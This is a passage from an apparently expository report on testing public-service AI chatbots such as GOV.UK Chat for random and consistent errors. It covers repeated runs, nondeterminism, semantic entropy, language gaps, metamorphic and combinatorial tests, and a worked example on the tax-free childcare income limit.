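Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the British team doesn't have these for the Claude model it uses. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unaltered but pause it at intervals, copy the half-written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, and drop some of the others. Their method also requires access to the model's internals, and it estimates the risk for only one fixed question at a time. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion, but only in very small models. They found that a method that tends to overestimate the risk is best for a cautious safety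 check, while a less biased one is best for a team that wants to avoid false alarms.

Testers who can see only a chatbot's answers have fewer options. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability that commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, would give extremely long answers. They find questions that produce fairly long answers, search near those questions for others that produce longer answers, and multiply the probabilities of the successive steps. Three steps with a probability of one in ten each give one in a thousand. But the questions come from an artificial process, and the researchers say that the results do not estimate how often such answers will occur in use. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe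 the field as "still in its infancy".

Several of these methods also depend on near misses. Fairly long answers are evidence that extremely long ones may occur, and a question with a 1 percent chance of producing a dangerous answer is evidence that another may have a 10 percent chance. Factual errors may occur without near misses. For example, a chatbot can answer English buyers' property tax questions perfectly but wrongly apply the English tax to every Scottish buyer, and no analysis of its answers to English buyers will reveal the error.

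## Whether wrong answers are random or consistent

The remedy for a chatbot's errors depends on whether they are random or consistent. A chatbot can avoid most random errors by comparing several of its own answers before it replies, but this does not prevent consistent errors.

### Two chatbots that score 90 percent

Suppose system A has a 10 percent chance of getting any question wrong each time it is asked, while system B always gets the same 10 percent of questions wrong and the rest right. If testers ask each system 1,000 questions once, both will score about 90 percent. Testers can tell the systems apart by asking each question five times, because A's wrong answers will mostly fall on different questions each time and B's will fall on the same ones.

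| Wrong answers in five runs | Questions, system A | Questions, system B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 590 | 900 |
| One | 328 | 0 |
| Two | 73 | 0 |
| Three or four | 9 | 0 |
| Five | 0 | 100 |

System A gives at least one wrong answer to 410 of the questions, but it gets nearly all of them right most of the time. A team could therefore have the chatbot generate five answers to each user's question and send the one that most of them agree on. The user would get a wrong answer only if three or more of the five were wrong, which happens with probability

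$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086 .$$

The vote cuts system A's error rate from 10 percent to about 0.9 percent. It leaves system B's at 10 percent, because when system B is wrong, it gives the same wrong answer all five times. Voting also costs five times as much to run, and a program has to decide which of the five paragraphs of advice agree.

Real chatbots' wrong answers fall somewhere between random and consistent. MyCity gave ten of eleven journalists the wrong answer about housing vouchers. Taking the majority answer from five runs would almost certainly have given the wrong answer and discarded the occasional right one. Voting helps with questions that a chatbot gets right more than half the time, but can make the others worse. If a question gets the same wrong answer in 60 percent of runs, that answer will win 68 percent of five-run votes.

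### How much repeated runs add

Testers who run each question five times have five times as many answers to grade, but they learn much less than they would from five times as many questions. How much less depends on the within-question correlation, $\rho$, which measures how alike the results of repeated runs are. It is 0 for system A and 1 for system B. If testers run $q$ questions $m$ times each, the results are worth about

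$$\frac{qm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With 200 questions, five runs each and a correlation of 0.8, this gives $1{,}000 / 4.2 \approx 238$. The margin of error around a 90 percent score would be 3.8 percentage points, compared with 4.2 points for running the 200 questions once and 1.9 points for running 1,000 different questions once. Even an unlimited number of runs would be worth only 250 independent answers, because the testers would still know about only 200 questions.

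Running many questions once and then repeating the ones the system got wrong is usually more efficient. In the example of 1,000 questions, testers would have about 100 failures. System A would answer about 90 of these correctly the second time, and system B none. That takes about 100 extra answers instead of 4,000. This plan misses random failures on questions the system happened to answer correctly the first time, so testers should also repeat any question where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

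### Why the same question gets different answers

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable next piece of text instead of choosing at random, but many commercial models no longer allow this setting. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested 14 deployments, each consisting of one model accessed through one supplier's service. Eight rejected a temperature of zero, and four accepted the setting but ignored it.

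Answers can vary even at temperature zero because of how computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model does billions of sums, and a change in their order can slightly change the probabilities it assigns.

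The order changes because of other users' requests, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. A server processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the hardware divides up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The same question can therefore get a different answer when the service is busy, so a team that tests overnight may see different answers from those users get at midday.

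To measure the effect, the company's researchers sent an openly available model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical until the physicist's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both are correct. Tiny rounding differences change the text only where two continuations are almost equally probable. Often both are acceptable, but the change is more serious if they give different deadlines.

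The search also adds variation, even when departments have not updated their pages. Suzuki found that rebuilding one common type of search index from identical data changed the results for 3 of 33 queries.

Suzuki's main experiment shows how much variation a customer of today's commercial models can expect. The models judged whether public documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement, answering "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine". Suzuki sent 70 requests to each of 14 deployments five times on each of two days, and 12 deployments changed at least one judgement. In the worst case, a deployment changed its judgement on 18 of the 70 requests within a day. One request to Claude Opus 5.5 asked whether a study had used at least two meters and taken at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. Over five runs, the model answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied"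 once and "Cannot determine" three times.

The models varied more in the evidence they quoted than in their judgements. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its judgement on 11 of the 70 requests but cited different passages on 23. A government chatbot might give the same advice twice but link to different pages, only one of which contains the condition the user needs to read.

A short test can also make a model look more stable than it is. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same judgement in all five runs of every request on each day, yet one or two of its judgements changed from the first day to the second. Suzuki notes that five identical runs rule out only a chance of change above 45 percent per run. If a chatbot gives the wrong tax deadline in one run out of twenty, five runs will catch the error only 23 percent of the time. To rule out a failure rate of 5 percent on a single question, testers would need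 59 correct answers in a row.

### Repeatable answers can still be wrong

Engineers can remove the variation if they control the computers that run the model. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of the sums no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The change made the system slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a deterministic mode, built on this work, for SGLang, a program for running language models.

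By October 2026, the slowdown from the fix had shrunk in at least one setup. Suzuki ran Google's open model Gemma 4 on a single server with eight senders making requests at once. Without the fix, the text varied on 58 of 70 requests and the judgement on five. The fix removed all of this variation and made the run 18 percent longer. Suzuki then made the whole system repeatable, including the search, and got the same results after interruptions, on later days and on another machine with the same type of chip. Changing the type of chip still altered 30 of 650 judgements on identical inputs. Suzuki's employer sells this system, and nobody outside the company has yet reproduced its results, though they agree with what Thinking Machines Lab found.

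The British government uses a commercial model and cannot rewrite its supplier's calculations. Even if it could, a fully repeatable chatbot could still give the same wrong answer every time, as system B does. Suzuki also makes this point, and measured only whether the judgements stayed the same, not whether they were correct.

Making system A repeatable would prevent some errors but could make others consistent. If a wrong answer comes from an occasional unlikely choice of words, always taking the most probable word will usually avoid it. But if a wrong answer is slightly more probable than the right one, people who used to get the right one 40 percent of the time may never get it. A repeatable chatbot may also answer differently when a question is reworded, because repeatability guarantees the same output only for exactly the same input.

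Repeatability is still useful to testers. When a user reports a wrong answer, the team can reproduce it and look for the cause. When the team changes the instructions and reruns the test set, it knows the change caused any difference in the answers. With an ordinary chatbot, some differences would be due to chance, and the team would need many runs to tell which.

### How often errors persist

Research on model size suggests that as models improve, consistent errors make up a growing share of their mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models of different sizes from two families on science and trivia questions. After each wrong answer, the model answered the same question 15 more times, and the error counted as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many self-consistent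 errors or slightly more.

These models were small and old by current standards and answered from memory without searching, so the numbers will not carry over to a government chatbot. The pattern is still plausible more generally. Better training may easily correct errors on questions a model answers inconsistently, but a model that has learned a popular misconception would be expected to give the same wrong answer each time.

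For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading consumer chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Fact-checkers assessed the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand against five criteria, one of which was whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

Full Fact found clear inconsistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer at all. The recurring weaknesses were that chatbots presented outdated information as current, and that several gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The invented buyer in Glasgow who is always given the English tax would be an example of the latter. The study's 22 questions are too few to show how common inconsistency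 or these recurring errors are, but the results suggest that someone who asks a chatbot the same question every day could miss its most important mistakes.

Different chatbots can also make the same error. In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and online manipulation, tested six chatbots on American election rules for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). It asked them 15 questions that an ordinary voter might ask about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, with web search switched on. When asked whether Pennsylvania would tell voters about a mistake on their postal ballot, all six wrongly said, in at least one language, that a missing or incorrect date on the envelope could by itself invalidate the vote. A court had ruled otherwise in 2025. Five of the six gave Arizona voters an outdated deadline for fixing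 a signature problem, five business days after the election instead of five calendar days.

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. A second model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which the first made self-consistent errors. This may be because models that answer from training alone can each have learned different mistakes, while models that search the web can all retrieve the same outdated page. The ISD researchers draw a similar distinction between states. Every model did fairly badly in Arizona, which the researchers attribute to a lack of easily found, up-to-date information. In Ohio the share of complete and accurate answers ranged from 30 to 83 percent across models, so the models' abilities probably mattered more.

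A government team can use the same comparison to decide what to fix. If several models make the same mistake when given the same pages, the problem is probably in the pages or the search, and switching to another model won't help. If only one model makes the mistake, switching may fix it.

An error can also depend on how broad a question is. Utah asks postal voters to write four digits from an identity document on the ballot, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When asked directly about the four digits, the models mentioned this fallback in 10 of 12 answers. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, nine mentioned the four digits, and only four of those explained the fallback. GOV.UK Chat showed the same pattern with the new reporting rules for landlords when Which? tested it. The people who most need to hear about a rule do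 not know that it exists, so they cannot ask about it by name. Testers who know the rule tend to ask about it that way, and may conclude that the chatbot handles it well.

### Methods that look for disagreement

Some automatic checks use variation between runs as a warning sign. A person who is making up an answer may change it when asked again, and the same is often true of a language model. One such method, semantic entropy, has the model answer a question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls into group $k$, the semantic entropy is

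$$-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k .$$

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers give 5 October as the deadline, and 0.69 if five give 5 October and five give 31 January. A team can have the chatbot abstain when the entropy is high. This is like checking that two tax calculations agree, but it works on free text.

Semantic entropy works well on errors that vary between runs. Tan and colleagues picked a wrong answer and a right one at random, and measured how often the method rated the wrong one as more doubtful. Guessing would do this half the time. For errors that varied, semantic entropy did it 82 to 92 percent of the time, depending on the model and the questions. For self-consistent errors it did so only 36 to 54 percent of the time, which is close to guessing or worse.

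When every run gives the same wrong answer, the entropy is by definition zero, its lowest possible value, because all the answers fall into one group. Some correct answers vary a little and have higher entropy, so the check may rate a consistent error as more reliable than a correct answer. A team that uses such a check to choose answers for human review will select few of the consistent errors.

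Asking the model whether its own answer was true worked somewhat better, at 53 to 75 percent on self-consistent errors, but it still worked less well on these than on errors that varied. Tan and colleagues had more success when they gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, and trained a small program to recognise signs of error in the second model's internal calculations. In one test, this program ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 87 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for a similar program that used the first model's calculations.

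A government team could try this even with a commercial chatbot, because only the second model has to be open to inspection. The team would need a large set of answers that experts had already marked as right or wrong, and the method might work less well on benefits advice than on trivia. It would also be a weak safeguard against errors like the one about Pennsylvania's ballots, since a second model that has learned the outdated rule may not flag the answer as wrong.

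### Errors concentrated in one language or dialect

One group of people may ask most of the questions that a chatbot consistently gets wrong. In the ISD study, 71 percent of the English answers to ordinary voters' questions were accurate and complete, compared with 55 percent of the Spanish answers. All six models did worse in Spanish.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Accurate and complete in Spanish |
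|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |

Omissions account for most of the gap between English and Spanish answers. Spanish speakers often got the correct basic answer without the deadline or exception they needed to act on it. Outdated or false answers were also more common in Spanish, at 18 percent compared with 12 percent in English. On the simple question of whether people can vote by post in their state, 42 percent of Spanish answers were accurate and complete, 35 percentage points fewer than in English. Some answers used literal translations that confused polling places with county election offices. Others cited no sources, probably because the model had not searched the web, and fewer than one in ten of those Spanish answers were complete.

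The researchers ran each question only once, so nobody can tell whether a particular Spanish error would recur. They also chose states with recently changed or disputed rules, which probably lowered the scores in both languages. But a gap of 16 points across 900 answers in each language is very unlikely to be due to chance, especially since every model scored lower in Spanish. Errors can therefore vary randomly from one run to the next while one group of users consistently gets more of them. Repeating the English questions would not reveal the problem, and the overall score would barely show it. If 5 percent of users asked in Spanish, the average would fall only from 71 to 70.2 percent.

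Testers also cannot assume the gap is the same for every kind of question. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions based on false claims about elections, the models rejected the claims 91 percent of the time in English and 89 percent in Spanish. A team that compared languages only on questions like these would have seen almost no difference.

The gap between languages is older than these models. In a 2024 test of five models on 25 election questions, Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* found inaccurate information in 52 percent of Spanish answers and 43 percent of English ones. The two studies graded answers differently, so they cannot show whether the gap has grown or shrunk, but it still existed two years later, even though models had improved.

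Answer quality can also vary between dialects of English. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, with questions in several dialects. Rufus gave lower-quality answers to questions in minoritized dialects, those whose speakers often face discrimination, and typing errors made the difference larger. A shopping assistant does a very different job from a benefits adviser, but MyCity had a similar weakness with unusual word order.

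Comparing a chatbot's responses across dialects can mislead if the paired texts also differ in other ways. Harvey and colleagues examined a widely used set of tweets in African American English, each paired with a version in standard English. The people who wrote the standard versions had often made the tweets more formal or removed swear words, so a model might respond differently for reasons unrelated to dialect. Harvey and colleagues instead generate versions of the same question that differ in dialect, and their method requires only the ability to ask the chatbot questions. A government team could use it before release, and outsiders could use it on any public chatbot afterwards.

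## Finding consistent failures on purpose

Someone usually has to suspect a consistent failure before they can find it. A directed test is a question written to provoke a suspected failure, whereas random sampling uses whatever users ask. Outsiders put a few directed questions to GOV.UK Chat around its launch in May 2026 and soon got wrong answers, although the chatbot had scored 90 percent in the government's own evaluation.

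### What outside testers found

National Technology News reported that Dan Neidle, a tax expert and former lawyer, had told *The Times* that the chatbot gave "misleading" answers. *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) mentions childcare thresholds and capital gains tax among the examples, and Public Sector Network describes the childcare exchange in detail. In the same month, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked the chatbot a series of common tax questions. The table shows the childcare exchange and three of LITRG's questions.

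| Question | Chatbot's answer | Correct law |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to my tax-free childcare if my income rises by £1,000 from £99,000? | You remain eligible, because no upper income limit affects you at that level | A parent who expects an adjusted net income over £100,000 cannot claim |
| Will I owe capital gains tax if I give a house to my sister? | No | The law treats the gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due |
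| My pension is £33,000. Must I give back my heating payment? | No, followed later by advice to check the income threshold | Anyone whose total taxable income is over £35,000 must repay it |
| My bank paid me £5,000 of interest. Must I file a tax return? | Not because of the interest, since the threshold is £10,000, but other factors may require one | The answer was correct |

The childcare answer may have reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. Under *The Childcare Payments (Eligibility) Regulations 2015*, parents meet the income condition if they do not expect their adjusted net income to exceed £100,000. Adjusted net income is roughly all taxable income minus certain pension contributions and gifts to charity. Someone with exactly £100,000 still qualifies, but one more pound, perhaps from bank interest, ends the entitlement. The chatbot neither mentioned the limit nor asked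 about other income. The department responsible for the chatbot rejected Neidle's criticism and called the answers appropriate. That is hard to accept here, because a parent who got this reply would have had no reason to check before accepting a bonus.

The answer about the house conflicts with GOV.UK's own guidance. *Tax when you sell property* says owners who give a property away should use its market value to work out their gain. LITRG's *Capital gains tax on gifts* explains that this applies to gifts to relatives other than a spouse or civil partner. Because the rule is on an ordinary GOV.UK page, the chatbot's lack of access to HMRC's manuals does not explain the mistake.

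The winter fuel answer is correct for someone with no other income, but a pensioner who also has £2,500 of taxable interest would have to repay the money. LITRG credits the chatbot with also telling the user to check, but warns that some people will read only the first line.

These results show that the chatbot can give wrong or misleading answers to plain questions. They don't measure how often it does so, because the testers chose the questions themselves, all of them about tax. Single exchanges also can't show whether the failures are consistent. The chatbot might have given a good answer about the house on the next run, so a tester who finds an error has to repeat the question before deciding whether the error is consistent.

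### Edges and combinations

Testers can look for consistent failures by starting from the rules instead of from users' questions. They go through the guidance on a topic and mark every number, date and exception. For each number, they write one question just below it, one exactly at it and one just above it. Some mistakes appear only at the exact number, as in ordinary software. For example, a chatbot that reads "over £100,000" as "£100,000 or more" gets the rule wrong only for someone with exactly £100,000. A chatbot needs more tests than ordinary software because it may also fail far from these numbers, or only when a question is worded a certain way.

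GOV.UK's page *Tax-Free Childcare* lists many points at which eligibility changes. Parents aged 21 or over must expect to earn at least £2,643.68 in the next three months, while those aged 18 to 20 need £2,256.80. The minimum does not apply to self-employed people who started their business less than 12 months ago. A parent who expects to earn £2,300 therefore meets the condition at 20 but not at 21, unless the exception for new businesses applies. A chatbot might explain each rule correctly when asked about it alone and still wrongly tell a new business owner that they earn too little to qualify.

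To find errors of this kind, testers have to combine conditions, and the number of combinations grows quickly. They can save work by testing every pair of conditions instead of every full combination. Three yes-or-no facts give eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair of answers.

| Test | Under 21 | Started a business in the past year | Has a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
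| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs. This method saves more tests as the number of facts grows. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests cover every pair. The tests can miss a failure that needs three particular facts at once. For example, none of the four tests above describes a parent under 21 with a new business and a partner.

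Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, even for a computer. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) give the example of eight features with five possible values each, which makes over 390,000 combinations. At five seconds a test, running them all would take more than 20 days. They also tested assistants for drivers with a combinatorial method and with random questions. On an assistant that controlled windows, lights and heating, the combinatorial tests found 1.6 to 3.2 times as many failures as the random questions, depending on the model. On a navigation assistant, the two methods found about the same number. Covering pairs probably helps most when a request contains many settings that the system has to get right together, as a benefit claim does.

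### Comparing answers with each other

For edge tests and combinations, an expert has to work out the right answer to each question. Metamorphic testing avoids much of this work by comparing the answers to two related questions. The tester alters a question in a way that should have a known effect, and checks whether the answer changes, or stays the same, as it should. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the requirement as

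$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1), f(x_2)) ,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two questions and $f(x)$ is the system's answer to $x$. If the relation $\mathcal{R}_i$ holds between the questions, then $\mathcal{R}_o$ must hold between the answers. For instance, if one question is a paraphrase of the other, the two answers should mean the same.

Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from earlier research and tried 36 of them on GPT-4 and two open models, in about 560,000 tests. The answers broke the expected relation in 18 percent of the tests. The researchers checked more than 900 of these failures by hand and judged 62 percent of them to be real faults. Many of the false alarms came from alterations that went too far, such as one that misspelled "capital" as "apitpul". According to *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing program, the share of false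 alarms ranged from 0 to 70 percent depending on the relation and the task. The method still takes little computing and human effort, because each test needs two or three calls to the model and people need to read only the failures.

A test may also fail by chance, so Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Of these, 62 percent failed in most of the ten runs and 28 percent failed in all ten. The models they tested are old, and current ones would probably fail less often. A government team would still need similar reruns to separate random failures from consistent ones.

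Metamorphic tests missed most of the errors that an answer key revealed. Of every 100 tests, about 37 had a wrong answer to the original question, and the metamorphic check flagged only 10 of those. If a model makes the same mistake on the original and reworded questions, its answers agree and the test passes, so rewording does little to expose a consistent failure. A chatbot that applies the English property tax to every buyer in Glasgow will probably make the same mistake when the question is paraphrased.

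The tester needs to change the question in a way that *should* change the answer. Replacing "Glasgow" with "Leeds" should produce a different tax, and if it does not, at least one of the answers is wrong. In most of the relations that Cho and colleagues collected, the answer should stay the same, so a government team would have to write many of the more useful relations itself.

### Simulated users

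LITRG's question about the heating payment gave only the person's pension. A one-question test can show whether the chatbot mentions the £35,000 limit, but not whether a conversation would reveal the user's other income. Testers can have a second language model play the user, with a set of facts, a goal and limited patience. The simulated pensioner might also receive £4,000 in rent and mention it only if asked. Because the testers know about the rent, they know that the pensioner should understand by the end of the conversation that the payment has to be repaid.

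Maiorano (2026), in *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*, tested one company's chat system with simulated users. The simulated users had different levels of knowledge, were skeptical, impatient or friendly, and gave up after two to eight turns. A full run cost $0.17, which Maiorano estimates is over 6,000 times cheaper than using people.

The simulated conversations also revealed failures that fixed questions missed. In one pattern, the user asked which option had the highest score and then told the system to apply it. The system named the right option but responded to the instruction with general advice about the settings panel. Across the tests, answer quality on the fixed questions was almost unrelated to quality in the conversations, with correlations between −0.15 and 0.14 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Maiorano studied a single product, and a language model judged whether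 the users had reached their goals. Simulated users may also explain themselves better than a worried claimant would, so their success is weaker evidence than their failures.

### Automated search for weak spots

A team can have a program use each failure to choose the next questions, instead of writing every test in advance. Sorokin and colleagues, several of whom work at BMW, describe each question as a list of features, such as the type of restaurant, the minimum rating, the politeness of the wording and the number of spelling mistakes. A language model turns the list into a question, the assistant answers it, and a program scores the answer. The search then mixes and alters the features of the questions that got the worst answers, and repeats the process with the new lists.

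This method builds on an earlier framework, *STELLAR* (2026), which aimed only to find as many failures as possible. The new version also rewards questions that differ from those already found. The table shows average results from two-hour searches on a navigation assistant that used GPT-5.

| Method | Failures found | Share of failure types covered |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 56 | 88% |
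| Combinatorial tests | 49 | 87% |
| Search for the most failures | 209 | 81% |
| Search that also rewards variety | 116 | 88% |

The search that aimed only for the most failures found nearly four times as many as random questions did, but those failures were of fewer types. A team that has 50 examples of one fault gains little from another 50. Rewarding variety restored the range of types and still found twice as many failures as random questions did. But on an industry prototype that controls car functions, also with GPT-5, the searches did no better than random questions.

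An automated search can run thousands of tests only if a program can recognise a bad answer. Sorokin and colleagues could compare a restaurant's actual rating with the one the driver had asked for. A search for bad tax advice would depend much more on a model to grade the answers, so it would tend to collect questions that the grader misjudges as well as those the chatbot gets wrong. A sensible search would look for questions about tax-free childcare whose answers do not contain "£100,000", because a program can check that exactly.

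### Experts who know where people go wrong

A program can vary a question thousands of times, but someone still has to decide which rules to test. An expert in the subject can often guess where a plausible answer will be wrong. For example, a tax adviser knows that people assume a gift cannot be taxable because nobody receives any money. The housing specialist who found several of MyCity's errors used this kind of knowledge.

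Departments also hold records of what confuses the public. HMRC's *Guidance Strategy Forum notes* (2026) list the tax authority's priorities for improving its guidance, chosen partly based on calls, complaints and the risk that people will break the rules. The priorities include guidance for people with several sources of income and people who may owe income tax on a pension for the first time. Testers could start with these topics, and should word the questions as a confused taxpayer would, without naming the rule.

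The GOV.UK Chat team did some testing of this kind before the launch. DSIT reports that its testers probed the chatbot with adversarial and edge-case questions to uncover "vulnerabilities and safety risks". They may have caught many faults that the public never saw. But resisting attempts to elicit something dangerous requires different skills from answering an ordinary question with a legal catch in it, so a chatbot's success at the first is little evidence that it can do the second.

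### Working through the childcare limit

The £100,000 income limit for tax-free childcare is an example of how much testing one rule needs. Suppose a parent meets all the other conditions. The testers write eight cases, and every question except the one about a salary rise makes clear that the parent has no other income or deductions.

| Facts in the question | Adjusted net income | Within the limit? |
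|---|---|---|
| Adjusted net income of £99,999 | £99,999 | Yes |
| Adjusted net income of £100,000 | £100,000 | Yes |
| Adjusted net income of £100,001 | £100,001 | No |
| Salary of £99,000, rising by £1,000 | Not yet known | Depends on other facts |
| Salary of £99,000 and £2,000 of bank interest | £101,000 | No |
| Salary of £104,000, with £4,000 paid into a personal pension | £99,000 | Yes |
| Taxable pay of £101,000, after £5,000 of pension contributions by salary sacrifice | £101,000 | No |
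| Adjusted net income of £60,000, with a partner on £100,001 | £60,000 and £100,001 | No |

The pension cases test whether the chatbot distinguishes salary from adjusted net income. *Personal Allowances*, GOV.UK's guide to the calculation, tells people to deduct £1.25 for every £1 they pay into a pension whose provider has already claimed basic-rate tax relief. The parent on £104,000 therefore deducts £5,000. With salary sacrifice, the contributions have already come out of taxable pay, as LITRG's *Adjusted net income* explains. A chatbot that deducts them again will calculate the parent's adjusted net income as £96,000 and wrongly say that the family can claim.

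The testers then write each case in five ways. One wording asks directly about the income limit. Another asks only whether anything will change, without mentioning a limit. A third is short and misspelled, a fourth wrongly assumes that the scheme has no limit, and a fifth puts the figures in the middle of a long message about nursery fees. They run each wording five times, which gives

$$8 \text{ cases} \times 5 \text{ wordings} \times 5 \text{ runs} = 200 \text{ runs} .$$

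Before seeing any answers, the testers agree on what every acceptable answer must contain:

- a statement that parents cannot claim if they expect an income *over* £100,000 in the current tax year;
- an explanation that the limit applies to adjusted net income rather than salary, with the main things to add or take off;
- a statement that the limit applies to each partner separately;
- the right conclusion for the facts given, or a request for the missing facts before any yes or no.

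The answer also must not promise that the family qualifies, because the scheme has other conditions.

In the salary-rise question from *The Times*, the parent may have other income, or the rise may start late in the tax year. The reported answer would fail on every item in the list. But a grader whose reference answer was only "still eligible at £100,000" might have passed it, so testers should specify the reasons as well as the conclusion.

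The pattern of failures helps testers identify the cause. If all 25 runs of one case fail, the chatbot probably has the rule wrong or never receives the right page. If all five runs of one wording fail and the others pass, the problem is in how the search or the model handles that wording. Scattered failures suggest chance. Testers can also compare cases. The conclusion must change when the figure goes from £100,000 to £100,001, but not when only the child's name changes.

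Generating 200 answers costs very little, but an expert who spent five minutes on each would need about 17 hours to read them. A department with 1,000 such rules would need nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten people working for a year. The department could reduce this time by having a program reject answers that omit the limit, and by checking 200 answers only for rules where a mistake would lose someone a lot of money or their home.

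These tests would very likely have caught the childcare error before release, because an income limit is one of the first things a tester would try, but this is easier to say in hindsight. A fairer trial would have experts write directed tests for a new chatbot, then count how many of the serious errors users later reported were already on their list. Without that count, nobody can say what share of consistent failures this approach finds. Failures found this way should stay out of the headline accuracy score, since the testers chose the questions expecting trouble.

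### Repairing what the tests find

Finding a failure helps the public only if the team can act on it. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) lists a guardrail, a better instruction and a filter as possible remedies, though the root cause may lie in the model itself. The Government Digital Service rules out fixes for single queries, so correcting the chatbot's answer about giving a house to a sister is not enough if it still answers incorrectly about a gift to a son.

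The fix depends on where the failure arose. If the guidance is unclear, its editors can rewrite the page, which also helps people who never use the chatbot. If the search fetched the wrong passage, engineers can change how it ranks pages. If the model had the right passage but left out a condition, the team can change the model's instructions, for example by telling it to give any income limit before it answers yes or no.

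HMRC has agreed to investigate a problem of this kind. At a meeting on 27 May 2026, members of its guidance forum complained that GOV.UK Chat gives a definitive answer before putting it in context, as it does in the winter fuel answer. Putting conditions first could improve answers on many topics at once, but it could also make good answers worse by placing a simple reply, such as the one about £5,000 of interest, after conditions that hardly ever apply.

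The team therefore has to retest more than the question that failed. It should rerun all 200 childcare tests, though 25 good answers in a row on one case rule out only a failure rate above about 11 percent. It should also test a related rule that nobody looked at while making the repair, such as the High Income Child Benefit Charge, which also uses adjusted net income and has a threshold of £60,000. *Personal Allowances* gives a worked example, in which a woman with a taxable income of £70,000 has an adjusted net income of £64,000 after pension contributions and a gift to charity. If the chatbot improves on childcare but not on child benefit, the repair has not generalised.

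Finally, the team should rerun a broad set of questions that the chatbot used to answer well. Maiorano describes a company that did this with every new version of its marketing assistant and added new failures to the set as it found them, expanding it from 59 scenarios to 133. In 38 runs, the tests caught two versions that had become much worse. Maiorano also warns against tests that fit the system's known good answers too closely, because they can hide new faults. The same problem can make repairs look more effective than they are. In the study with simulated users, targeted fixes raised the share of successful conversations from about 57 to 70 percent in two weeks, but some of that gain may be specific to the scenarios the developers were working on.

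If the chatbot keeps failing on income limits after several attempts, the team can have the router send all such questions to the official eligibility page. This would fix every question of that type rather than a single query, and testers could check it by machine. Parents would lose the convenience of a direct answer, but the page would show them the limit.

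## Telling a right answer from a wrong one

An accuracy figure is the share of answers that a grader accepted, so it depends on the grader as well as the chatbot. *GPBam* (2026), a test of language models on German public law exams, notes that grading is difficult partly because good answers can differ substantially in wording. An answer can also mislead even if every sentence in it is true. GOV.UK Chat's reply about the winter heating payment did this by giving a plain "no" before the income limit.

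### One answer under three rules

The Open Data Institute found that Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, told a small charity to follow the standard Self Assessment deadline without asking about the charity's legal form. A charity's legal form determines which tax return it must file and when. Suppose a chatbot gives a similar answer: "The deadline for online Self Assessment returns is 31 January. You may have to pay a penalty if you file late."

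Both sentences are true, so a grader who checks only that official guidance supports each fact will pass the answer. A grader who requires all the necessary facts will fail it. Self Assessment is for charities set up as trusts, while a charity set up as a company sends a company tax return, due 12 months after its accounting period ends. A grader who asks whether a reader could safely act on the first line will also fail the answer, because a charitable company whose accounting year ends on 31 December would file a month late by following it.

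Rewording the answer changes which rules it passes.

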